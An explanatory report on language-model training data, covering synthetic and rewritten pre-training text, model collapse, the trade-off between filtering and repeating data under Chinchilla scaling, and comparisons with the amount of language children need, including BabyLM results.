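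These models were tiny. By the same formula, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, 30,000 times the largest budget here. Patel and Han think that work on model design mainly made very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory, and small runs can't show that benefit. They also suspect that large models gain less from careful data selection.

The choice of tests matters as much as the amount of text. The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText, presumably because little of that material helps with short quiz questions in plain English. The eight tests that Penedo and colleagues used to design FineWeb are all among the ten in OLMES, and UltraFineWeb is a selection from FineWeb. Some of the 12-fold saving therefore comes from fitting the newer text to this kind of test. Programming tasks might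 have given a very different ratio.

Data accounts for much less progress by another measure. The forum comment *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data* quotes research that compared known improvements in model design and training with an estimated 22,000-fold saving in computing between 2012 and 2023. These improvements accounted for a saving of about 6,930-fold, which leaves a factor of about three for better text and everything else. But the commenter points out that these experiments seem to have measured loss on pre-training text, and the effect of better data would be more likely to show up in what a model can do.

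### Text that models write

Curated collections like these are mostly selected from the same finite web, but language models can add to it by writing new text. In 2023, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft used such text to train phi-1, a Python programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, very small for its time. They pre-trained it on about 6 billion tokens of human-written code, filtered by a classifier trained on GPT-4's ratings, and 1 billion tokens of textbook-like lessons written by GPT-3.5. They then fine-tuned it on machine-written exercises. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, more than many models ten times its size.

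However, the exercises that raised the score from 29% to 50.6% look a lot like the test. To check whether this explained the gain, Gunasekar's team deleted more than 40% of the exercises, including everything that resembled a test problem, and the retrained model still beat StarCoder, a much larger model. Microsoft did not release the training data, so outsiders could not repeat the check. Later in 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues showed that the usual searches for copied text miss reworded test problems, and they found reworded HumanEval problems in a set of exercises that a GPT model had written. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular test of school arithmetic, and some models, including later Phi models, did worse on them than on the old ones.

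The doubts concern the headline score more than the method. In an experiment with a smaller, 350-million-parameter model, filtering the human-written code raised the HumanEval score from 12.2% to 17.7%, and adding the machine-written lessons raised it to 20.1%.

A model that writes training text from scratch tends to produce repetitive text, so most developers now give it a web page to rewrite. Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model rephrase C4 pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. Training on a mixture of original and rephrased pages reached the same performance about three times as fast as training on the originals alone. Nvidia later rephrased two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset.

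For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to find out what makes rewriting work. In the standard experiment, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Half came from original pages that FineWeb's classifier had rated 4 or 5, and half from rewritten versions of such pages. Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, rewrote the pages. The researchers averaged the scores on 12 tests. The scores are low because the models are small.

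| Training text | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Original pages rated 4 or 5 | 11.8 |
| DCLM's selection, original | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as lists of questions and answers | 14.5 |
| Half rewritten as tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

The instruction given to the rewriting model mattered more than the model's size. With the mathematics instruction, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave a score of 14.8, below the 15.3 of the 1-billion version, though the 270-million version was too weak, at 13.8. The best rewriter was Hugging Face's SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters. It often failed to follow the instruction, and only 68% of the mathematics texts examined had a complete solution. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instruction every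 time, but 115 of its 1,000 texts opened with the same words. Niklaus and colleagues attribute SmolLM2's advantage to the variety of its texts, though it had also been trained on rewriting tasks.

Rewriting also made poor pages useful. A model trained only on pages rated 0 or 1 scored 8.8, and one trained only on pages rated 4 or 5 scored 11.8. Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten versions of the poor ones raised the score to 13.0.

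Part of this gain comes from text that resembles the tests. Rewriting web pages as tables with questions raised the score on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is in a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM's selection. That alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average, on which the best version of the researchers' final dataset beat DCLM's selection by 3.4 points. Scores on HellaSwag and on a test of physical common sense fell. The gain does not appear to come from leaked answers, since the rewritten text overlapped with test questions slightly less often than the original web pages did.

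Rewriting and filtering can also be done in a single step. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026), a language model reads the raw code of a web page along with a written description of useful training text, and either produces clean text or discards the page. From the same pages, this method kept 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models with up to 2.9 billion parameters also reached as much as 12.9% lower loss when trained on the result. By this measure, much of what DCLM discards was worth keeping. Because the language model is too slow to process the whole web, Liang trained three small models to imitate it. They made the same decision to keep or discard a page 94.6% of the time, and produced a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

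### Without fresh human text

Niklaus and colleagues also trained models on rewritten text alone, and every format did worse than when mixed with original pages. The score for tutorials fell from 14.3 to 12.3, but the score for mathematics problems fell only from 15.3 to 15.2. Scores dropped mostly on tests of everyday language and common sense.

A worse problem can develop when each model in a series is trained on the previous one's output. A model's text under-represents whatever is rare. If one sentence in 1,000 uses an unusual construction, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not including it, and a model trained only on that sample can't learn it. The next model then learns from an even narrower range of text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect, which they call model collapse, in a series of small models. When given a passage about medieval church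 architecture to continue, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In that experiment, each generation's output replaced the text before it. When Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human text and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. Developers who mix rewritten pages with originals are closer to this second case. But keeping the old text doesn't provide newer information. An account of this year's floods has to come from somebody who saw them or spoke to those who did. A web crawl collects such accounts together with pages that models wrote, usually with nothing to distinguish them.

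## Does filtering text still help when computing power is plentiful?

Filters raise the average quality of pre-training text by discarding most of it. DCLM's filters, for example, kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens. Discarding the rest does no harm when a training run is too short to use all the text the filters kept. With a larger computing budget, the run uses up that text, and developers must then either repeat it or add text they had rejected.

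### Twenty tokens per parameter

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on a larger model or on more text. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A larger model shrinks the first term and more text shrinks the second. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the next word is not always predictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the text means halving the size of the model.

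The exponents α and β came out nearly equal, at roughly 0.35. The loss is then lowest where the first two terms are the same size, which gives

D/N = (B/A)^(1/0.35)

The formula no longer contains the budget, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is about the same for small and large models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through this derivation and finds that B has to be about 2.85 times A to give the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, since 2.85^(1/0.35) ≈ 20.

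Hoffmann's team tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large that was trained with the same amount of computing on a quarter as much text. GPT-3 was also far from the rule, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a given training cost and ignores the cost of running the model. A company with many users saves money by training a smaller model for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Llama 3 8B as an example, with roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts its ratio of tokens to parameters at over ten times Chinchilla's.

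Under the rule, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, and training it takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If its developers use only DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens, they have to go through the dataset 5.3 times.

### Reading the same text again

Could developers find 20 trillion good tokens instead? Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that Common Crawl held about 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 100 to 260 trillion, and that all the pages a search engine indexes held about 510 trillion. They thought developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, once they had removed the copies, without much harm to the model. The largest training sets they knew of held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, developers would use up the public stock some time between 2026 and 2032. (The estimate allows for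 a few repeated readings.)

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated readings are worth. They trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters on parts of C4. In one comparison, the largest model read 178 billion tokens in total. When these were 44 billion tokens read four times, its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than when every token was fresh. After about four readings the cost starts to show, and beyond about 16 there is little left to gain. Their formula for the value of repeated text is

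equivalent fresh tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of readings after the first, and 15 is a constant fitted to the experiments. By this formula, reading a text four times is equivalent to reading 3.7 times as much fresh text once, and reading it sixteen times is equivalent to reading 10.5 times as much. However many times the text is read, the equivalent is never more than 16 times as much fresh text.

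The table applies the formula to the trillion-parameter model and three collections from the last section.

| Collection | Tokens | Readings needed for 20 trillion | Equivalent fresh tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 1.3 | 19.9 trillion |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 5.3 | 17.9 trillion |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 15.4 | 13.3 trillion |

By this formula, DCLM's strict filter leaves such a model with the equivalent of about a tenth less text, which better pages could easily make up for. FineWeb-Edu's filter leaves it with the equivalent of a third less. The formula comes from much smaller models, though, and it compares repeated text with fresh text of the same quality. It also doesn't account for the rise in loss that Muennighoff and colleagues saw partway through training in models that read the same text 44 times.

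Muennighoff's team also tested filtering. Scores on 19 language tasks improved when they kept only the quarter of documents that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, and trained on them about twice. Scores did not improve when they removed every document with an overlapping passage, which left so little text that they had to train on it four times. They recommended reserving filters for noisy collections and adding computer code to clean ones. Code could replace up to half of the text without lowering scores on ordinary language tasks.

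### Good text repeated, or more text read once

Deciding whether to repeat good text or add worse text requires experiments that vary both repetition and quality. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM with RefinedWeb, a less strictly filtered collection of web text. DCLM consists of the tenth of RefinedWeb that a quality classifier rated highest. They trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, which were either RefinedWeb text read once or a 25.2-billion-token sample of DCLM read ten times.

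With the usual settings, training on the same text ten times gave the model a score of 0.489 on 22 tasks, compared with 0.550 when it was trained once on ten times as much DCLM text. The researchers then doubled the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so makes it harder for the model to memorise particular pages. This raised the score to 0.523, above that of the model trained once on RefinedWeb. The result also held at smaller training budgets, so a developer can filter strictly even when too little text remains to fill the budget without repeats.

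Fang and colleagues expected DCLM to lose its advantage if text became much scarcer than computing power, with a few passes over RefinedWeb then beating a great many over DCLM. They also found that a larger model trained on the same number of tokens tolerated less repetition.

Most languages are closer to that situation than English is. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) took 496 million German web pages and built three filters, one each for coherent text, informative text and text that explains things well. They then trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller collections until they reached that total.

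| Training text | Different tokens | Readings | Average score on six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent pages | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Pages that explain well | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Pages that pass all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another team's strict filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The strictest of Aynetdinov and colleagues' own filters performed best, and its lead grew slightly, from 4.9 points to 5.1, with models of a billion parameters. The lead held when the budget doubled to 200 billion tokens, even though the model trained on the filtered text was by then reading its 28 billion tokens for the seventh time while the other was still getting new pages. After fine-tuning on German instructions, AI judges marked 19.7% of the filtered model's answers correct, compared with 11.2% of the other's. However, the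 filter in the last row of the table discarded even more text and did worse than no quality filter at all, which they attribute to the weaker models used to rate the pages.

In both studies, the models trained on the less strictly filtered text only once. That is a fair comparison for someone with a fixed computing budget, but it can't show how useful that text would be to someone with enough computing power to train on it ten times.

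In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of training, though with models that match images to captions. They started from 128 million images with captions, and a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions fitted best. When the model trained on 128 million examples, seeing each selected pair ten times, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tests by 7.5 points. Past about 450 million examples, or some 35 viewings of each selected pair, the unfiltered images did better. With a second filter, keeping the best 10–20% worked best for the shortest training and keeping 40% worked best for the longest. Goyal and colleagues concluded that how strict a filter should be depends on how long the model will train. The point at which unfiltered data does better could be quite different for language models, because image-caption models learn by comparing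 each image with many captions, so extra pairs help them in a way that has no close parallel in predicting text.

### No filter at all

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, set the budget aside entirely. They asked for the lowest loss that anyone could get from a collection of text D at any cost:

L*(D) = the minimum, over model size M and training length, of the loss after training on D

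In practice, the researchers trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer, adjusting the weight decay each time, until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of computing power. Within that limit, the models could make as many passes as were useful over any collection, whether small and strictly filtered or large and dirty.

The researchers could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens from DCLM's pool of 240 trillion. They then filtered each sample, to keep the ratio of filtered to unfiltered text roughly the same as in the full crawl. The smallest sample went through five filters.

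| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least two common English words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Not too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Classified as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM (RefinedWeb, minus copies and pages a classifier rates low) | 2.1% | 14 million |

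The researchers measured loss on three other collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of machine-written educational texts. As the computing budget grew, the unfiltered text went from worst to best. With 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text never caught up with those trained on the four looser filters, however long it trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions once the models had read it enough times, and larger models reached that point sooner.

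This result is strange because more than 70% of the sample had failed the test for English, and the three evaluation texts are in English. Yet a large enough model predicted English better when its training included the text that the filters removed. DCLM's 14 million tokens were perhaps too few for a fair trial, so Mohri and colleagues gave the models 100 million DCLM tokens instead, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

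They then deliberately added two kinds of junk text. The first was random strings of 10,000 invented "words", each three to eight letters long. These strings hurt small models, but the harm shrank as models grew. The second was extra web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. After about 11 billion training tokens, models with 330 million parameters had a lower loss when trained on any of these mixtures except the largest than when trained on the original sample alone. The researchers suggest that shuffled pages still contain some information. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" puts "France" near "Paris" in any order.

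Unfiltered text needed more training to beat RefinedWeb when the sample was larger. A model with a billion parameters had to read a 670-million-token sample about once, a 2-billion-token sample three times and a 10-billion-token sample ten times. The largest sample had 15 times as much text as the smallest but needed about 150 times as much training. The German study therefore can't contradict Mohri's, because its billion-parameter model read 100 billion random tokens only once, and a model of that size already needed ten readings of a sample a tenth as large. Increasing the model along with the sample reduced the number of readings needed. Mohri and colleagues fitted a line to these crossing points and extended it to predict that the whole 240-trillion-token pool would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOPs.

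### Why a large model might shrug off junk

Mohri and colleagues offer an explanation from a much simpler kind of model, which predicts a list of numbers by multiplying another list by a matrix. The matrix's rank, r, limits how many separate patterns it can hold. Suppose the data mix several tasks whose inputs never overlap, so that a model can always tell which task it is facing. Each pattern has a strength σ, which is larger if the pattern is pronounced or its task is common. The lowest possible error is then

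error = noise + the sum of σ² over the patterns that do not fit

The model has room for r patterns, so it keeps the r strongest and loses the others. Suppose junk has a strength of 3, news 2 and chemistry 1. With room for two patterns, the model learns junk and news, and the missing chemistry adds 1² = 1 to its error. Filtering out the junk would remove this error by making room for chemistry. With room for three, the error is already at its minimum, so filtering doesn't reduce it.

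This result fits the finding that junk text hurt small models but not large ones. It applies to a linear model with unlimited data, so it doesn't prove that transformers work the same way. It also explains only why junk stops doing harm. Explaining why shuffled pages helped still requires the earlier idea that they contain some information.

The argument breaks down when bad text looks just like good text. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that, whatever its size. Mohri and colleagues work out when a filter would help. Let p be the share of the relevant text that gives the right answer, c the share of correct statements that the filter keeps, and w the share of wrong ones. Filtering then lowers the loss by

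−log(p + (1 − p) × w/c)

If 90% of the text is correct, a filter that keeps half of the correct statements and a quarter of the wrong ones lowers the loss by 0.05. A very strict filter that keeps 2% of the correct statements and 4% of the wrong ones raises the loss by 0.10. A filter therefore helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong statements than of the correct ones, and a filter that selects tidy, well-written prose may not do that.

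To estimate how much of the web is false in this way, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Biology and genetics were similar, and for world religions no page contradicted the answer. These results are reassuring about college biology but are weak evidence about diets or elections, where people have reasons to publish falsehoods. The researchers describe the study as only an initial one.

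### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

The prediction of 10³⁰ FLOPs depends on extending a line far beyond the samples. The samples differ in size by a factor of 15, and the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. Mohri and colleagues fitted the line in two ways, assuming either 600 tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool, and both gave about the same budget.

The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the models behind it are so different. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOPs can train a model of about 17 trillion parameters with about 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the same compute can train a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Some of Muennighoff's models started getting worse at close to 42 passes, and Mohri's own models got worse in their longest runs even with adjusted weight decay.

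Near-copies of pages are another problem, because they are much more common in the full crawl than in a small random sample. When Fang's team built DCLM from 20 times as many crawl files, the share of near-copies rose from 33% to 83%. Training once on the whole crawl therefore repeats some pages many times. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this to change their conclusion, but their samples were too small to test it. Their pool also predates 2023, so it has few pages written by language models.

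Whether filtering helps can also depend on the measure, because a filter can raise exam scores without lowering the loss. Loss is a smoother measure than a short quiz, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, recommends it for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, when models learn to solve science problems and write code.

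Quality classifiers like DCLM's learn from a small reference set of good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a classifier ranks a page by how common that kind of page is in the reference set divided by how common it is on the web, and not simply by how closely it resembles the reference set, as people tend to assume. Suppose recipes make up 1% of both the reference set and the web, while explanations of chemistry make up 0.1% of the reference set and 0.001% of the web. The ratio is 1 for recipes and 100 for chemistry, so a strict filter keeps the chemistry and drops the recipes, even though the reference set has ten times as many recipes.

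The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered more and more strictly. Scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. Loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose, and with two of the reference sets the strictest filter gave a higher loss than no filter. When they divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score, the loss kept falling only on the top parts, which were the most like the exam questions. So this kind of filter pushes a model towards exam-like text and away from other text.

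That makes it hard to compare the studies. Fang's and Aynetdinov's teams measured exam-type tasks, where quality filters look best. Mohri's team measured loss, where filters look worse, even though all three evaluation texts had been filtered or written to be educational, which should have favoured the filters. Mohri's team also checked three sets of easy questions and found roughly the same pattern, with a lot of noise. Their large-scale prediction covers only loss, and only RefinedWeb, which is filtered by rules rather than a quality classifier. The computing budget at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text could well be higher for exams than for loss.

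### The budgets of 2026

10³⁰ FLOPs is far more than anyone uses for training. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10²⁶, less than a ten-thousandth of that. In a forum thread about the announcement, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that the wording allows for the largest models having used more. Mohri and colleagues put the biggest pre-training runs near 5 × 10²⁶ and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the computation used for training grew at that pace, going from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ would take almost eight years.

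At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the Chinchilla rule gives a model of about 900 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, which is under 8% of the 240-trillion-token pool. Developers therefore have to choose which tokens to use, and there is no good reason to choose at random. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering should still matter when computing power is the limit.

How strict the filter should be is less clear. At the 600 tokens per parameter that Mohri's team took from DeepSeek V4, a recent Chinese model, the same computing budget allows about 170 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens. The model would have to read DCLM 26 times, which Muennighoff's formula treats as equivalent to only about 50 trillion fresh tokens. It would read FineWeb fewer than seven times, equivalent to about 86 trillion. A developer training a relatively small model for a very long time may therefore already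 do better with the looser collection, unless DCLM's pages are good enough to compensate. Nobody has published that comparison at this scale.

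## Do language models need far more text than people do?

The training budgets in the last section run to tens of trillions of tokens, more than a person could hear or read in tens of thousands of lifetimes. Pre-trained models need few labels for a new task, but critics point out that they first train on an enormous amount of text, while children learn to talk from far less language.

### Counting the words

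In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel estimated that leading language models train on close to a million times as much text as a person takes in. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. A word is often slightly more than one token, but the difference matters little here. He puts the training text of the leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times the person's total, and a ratio of a million requires 200 trillion, so his estimate holds only in the upper part of his range.

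Other estimates count words only up to a younger age. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, says toddlers start producing sentences after hearing about 10 to 30 million words (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* deliberately overestimates how many words a four-year-old has heard by assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, and adds that the true number is probably ten to a hundred times lower. The table compares these estimates with a model trained on 20 trillion tokens.

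| Person | Words so far | The model's text is larger by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toddler starting to make sentences (Frank) | 10–30 million | 670,000–2 million |
| Four-year-old, deliberately high (*AI Learning Efficiency*) | 105 million | 190,000 |
| Eighteen-year-old (Patel) | 200 million | 100,000 |

Language models train on far more text than children need to learn a language, and the gap has grown as models have grown. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that models get 1,000 to 10,000 times as much language as a child, who learns from under 100 million words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about 3,000 times the child's total.

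The largest ratios come from comparing the words a toddler has heard with all the text a large model was trained on, although the model can explain many things the toddler can't. A fairer test trains a model on about as much text as a person gets and then checks what it can do. But some people object to the word count itself as a measure.

### Evolution and the senses

Patel argues that the genome is too small for a newborn to count as a pre-trained model, even though evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, whereas the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, which strengthens his point. It has about three billion letters, and each of the four possible letters needs only two bits, so 750 megabytes would be enough. People also don't inherit the words of a language, since a child of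 Korean parents who grows up in Finland learns Finnish.

Patel thinks evolution more likely produced a good learning procedure, including the objectives that guide the brain's learning, and that the learning itself still happens within a lifetime. That would explain why children need so little text. It would also mean that the gap is real and that language models lack something the brain has.

He adds that evolution can't explain why models still need so much data after pre-training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but AI developers hire hundreds of experts to teach a model a single skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would practise it once or twice. The large sums that developers pay experts support his argument. However, LIMO's 800 worked solutions were enough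 to change how a model did mathematics, so his description fits best where pre-training has covered a skill poorly.

Word counts leave out what children see, touch and do. Patel estimates that including the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Even 100 billion is 200 times less than 20 trillion. He also argues that this input can't be what makes people intelligent, since blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, and deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This shows that a person can do without any one of these senses, but not that a mind could develop on words alone, because a blind child still touches things and moves around.

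Experiments with pictures have so far given this idea little support, though they are small. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears, had a track in which half the text came with images. In 2025 the track received one entry, which averaged 49.0 on language tasks. The organisers' models with images scored up to 55.8, and a GPT-2 trained on text alone scored 55.4. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the ready-made image features given to entrants may have held the models back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for handling objects.

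### Grammar needs less text than common sense

Models also know about far more subjects than any one person, including medicine and several programming languages, so it is reasonable that they need more text. If that is the reason, they should need much less text to learn the skills that everybody has. Yian Zhang and colleagues at New York University tested this in 2020 by training versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the original, which was trained on about 30 billion.

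One test Zhang's team used, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The keys to the car are lost" and "The keys to the car is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The team also trained small classifiers on the models' internal features to check whether those features contained information such as a word's part of speech. Models trained on 10 to 100 million words had learned most of the features of grammar and meaning that the team tested. On common-sense knowledge and the harder comprehension tasks, scores were still rising steeply beyond a billion words.

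Grammar therefore takes roughly as much text as a child hears. Common sense may take more because people seldom write down what every reader already knows, such as that a dropped cup falls or that a wet towel is heavier than a dry one. A child learns such things by dropping cups, whereas a model has to learn them from the few texts that mention them. If this explanation is right, the senses do matter, though more for knowledge of the world than for language.

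### What BabyLM models can do

BabyLM has run every year since 2023. Its main tracks allow 100 million words or 10 million, and the organisers supply a collection that entrants may replace with their own. About 28 million of its 100 million words are speech addressed to children, and most of the rest comes from children's stories, film subtitles, other conversation and the simplified English version of Wikipedia. (The collection turned out to contain more toxic and hateful sentences than BERT's training text, so the organisers released a cleaned version for 2026.)

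At first, entrants to the BabyLM contest could train on the text as many times as they liked. In 2024 the models that used more computing tended to score higher, and since 2025 the organisers have capped the total number of words a model can read in training, including repeats. The cap is one billion words, or 100 million in the smaller track, which usually means ten readings of the text. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for it in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. No child hears every sentence hundreds of times, and a contest that rewards repetition favours laboratories with more computers. The organisers left FLOPs unlimited, partly because entries probably don't use more computation than a child's brain does.

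The table gives average scores on language tasks for some of the 2025 models. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024 and served as a baseline in 2025, trains one network both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, trained in the ordinary way | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry of 2025 on these tasks | 58.3 | 58.4 |

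GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words outperformed GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so at this scale a better training method helped more than using ten times as much text. The organisers had not tuned GPT-2 very carefully, which somewhat exaggerates GPT-BERT's advantage.

The 2025 winner with 10 million words was trained to fill in hidden words, mostly those it found hardest to predict. The winner with 100 million, a diffusion model, learned to restore text with varying numbers of words missing, but it did not match the previous year's method. Ordering the text from easy to hard, to imitate childhood, was again the most popular approach, and it again did less well than changing the network or what it learns to predict. Splitting words into meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, greatly improved one team's models.

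The organisers compared the entries with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. On BLiMP, some models limited to 100 million words did about as well. On GLUE's comprehension tasks, all of them fell short of both Llama and people, even after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 labelled examples per task. This matches what Zhang's team found. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), writing about the first contest, also conclude that a human-scale amount of text is enough to learn robust grammar, though not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns.

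In BLiMP, a model only has to choose between two finished sentences, which is much easier than writing something sensible. Frank describes a GPT-2 trained on 30 million words as a "nonsense generator". Raha Askari and colleagues compared models trained on 100 million words with children on a test of recognising when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. The models did much worse. So a model trained on about as many words as a child hears can match a much larger model on grammar but still be far worse than the child at working out what people mean.

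In 2026 the contest added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, with 100 million words split between them in any proportion. The organisers adjust the count for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content, so that 100 megabytes of English equal about 105 of Dutch. A separate contest, *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), covered only Chinese. The organisers of the main contest dropped the track for images and another in which a larger model acted as a teacher. In 2025 the best entry with a teacher scored 54.4 on language tasks, against 58.4 for the best new entry that learned from text alone, although children learn partly by talking with adults.

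### Learning from the prompt

A large model can pick up a new task from a few worked examples in its input, which looks much like a person's ability to learn quickly. But the model's ability depends on the text it was trained on. The BabyLM organisers wanted to replace some of their fine-tuning tests with prompts, but found that models trained on so few words could not learn reliably from examples in the input.

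One known reason involves induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. A model needs them to continue a pattern that has only just appeared in its input. Charpentier and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues in which induction heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person would need 210 to 430 years to get through that much text. BabyLM's cap of one billion words, repeats included, is well below that amount.

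Few-shot prompting therefore says nothing in favour of a model's text efficiency.

### Bigger models

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large as a leading model, which Patel guesses has 5 trillion parameters. Larger models learn more from the same text, so the gap between how much text models and people need may close as models grow.

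Patel tests this with the Chinchilla formula from the last section, where the terms for model size and text are about equal at the best balance. An infinitely large model would remove the model-size term, and the text term could then double without raising the loss. With an exponent of 0.35, doubling it means cutting the text by a factor of

2^(1/0.35) ≈ 7

Patel estimates, using the constants in Hoffmann's paper, that an infinite increase in model size would reduce the amount of text a model needs by only about a factor of ten. If models need 100,000 times as much text as people, an infinitely large one would still need 10,000 times as much. He concludes that people learn in some fundamentally different way.

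*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's networks are far too small for the amount of text they train on. The paper comes from Q Labs, a company that studies how to learn more from fixed data. The Chinchilla rule gives a model one parameter for every 20 tokens, while a person has about 500,000 synapses for every word heard by adulthood. If the human ratio is the right one, today's networks are ten million times too small. The Chinchilla formula can't settle whether models should be that large, because Hoffmann's team fitted it to models that read each token once and had far fewer parameters per token.

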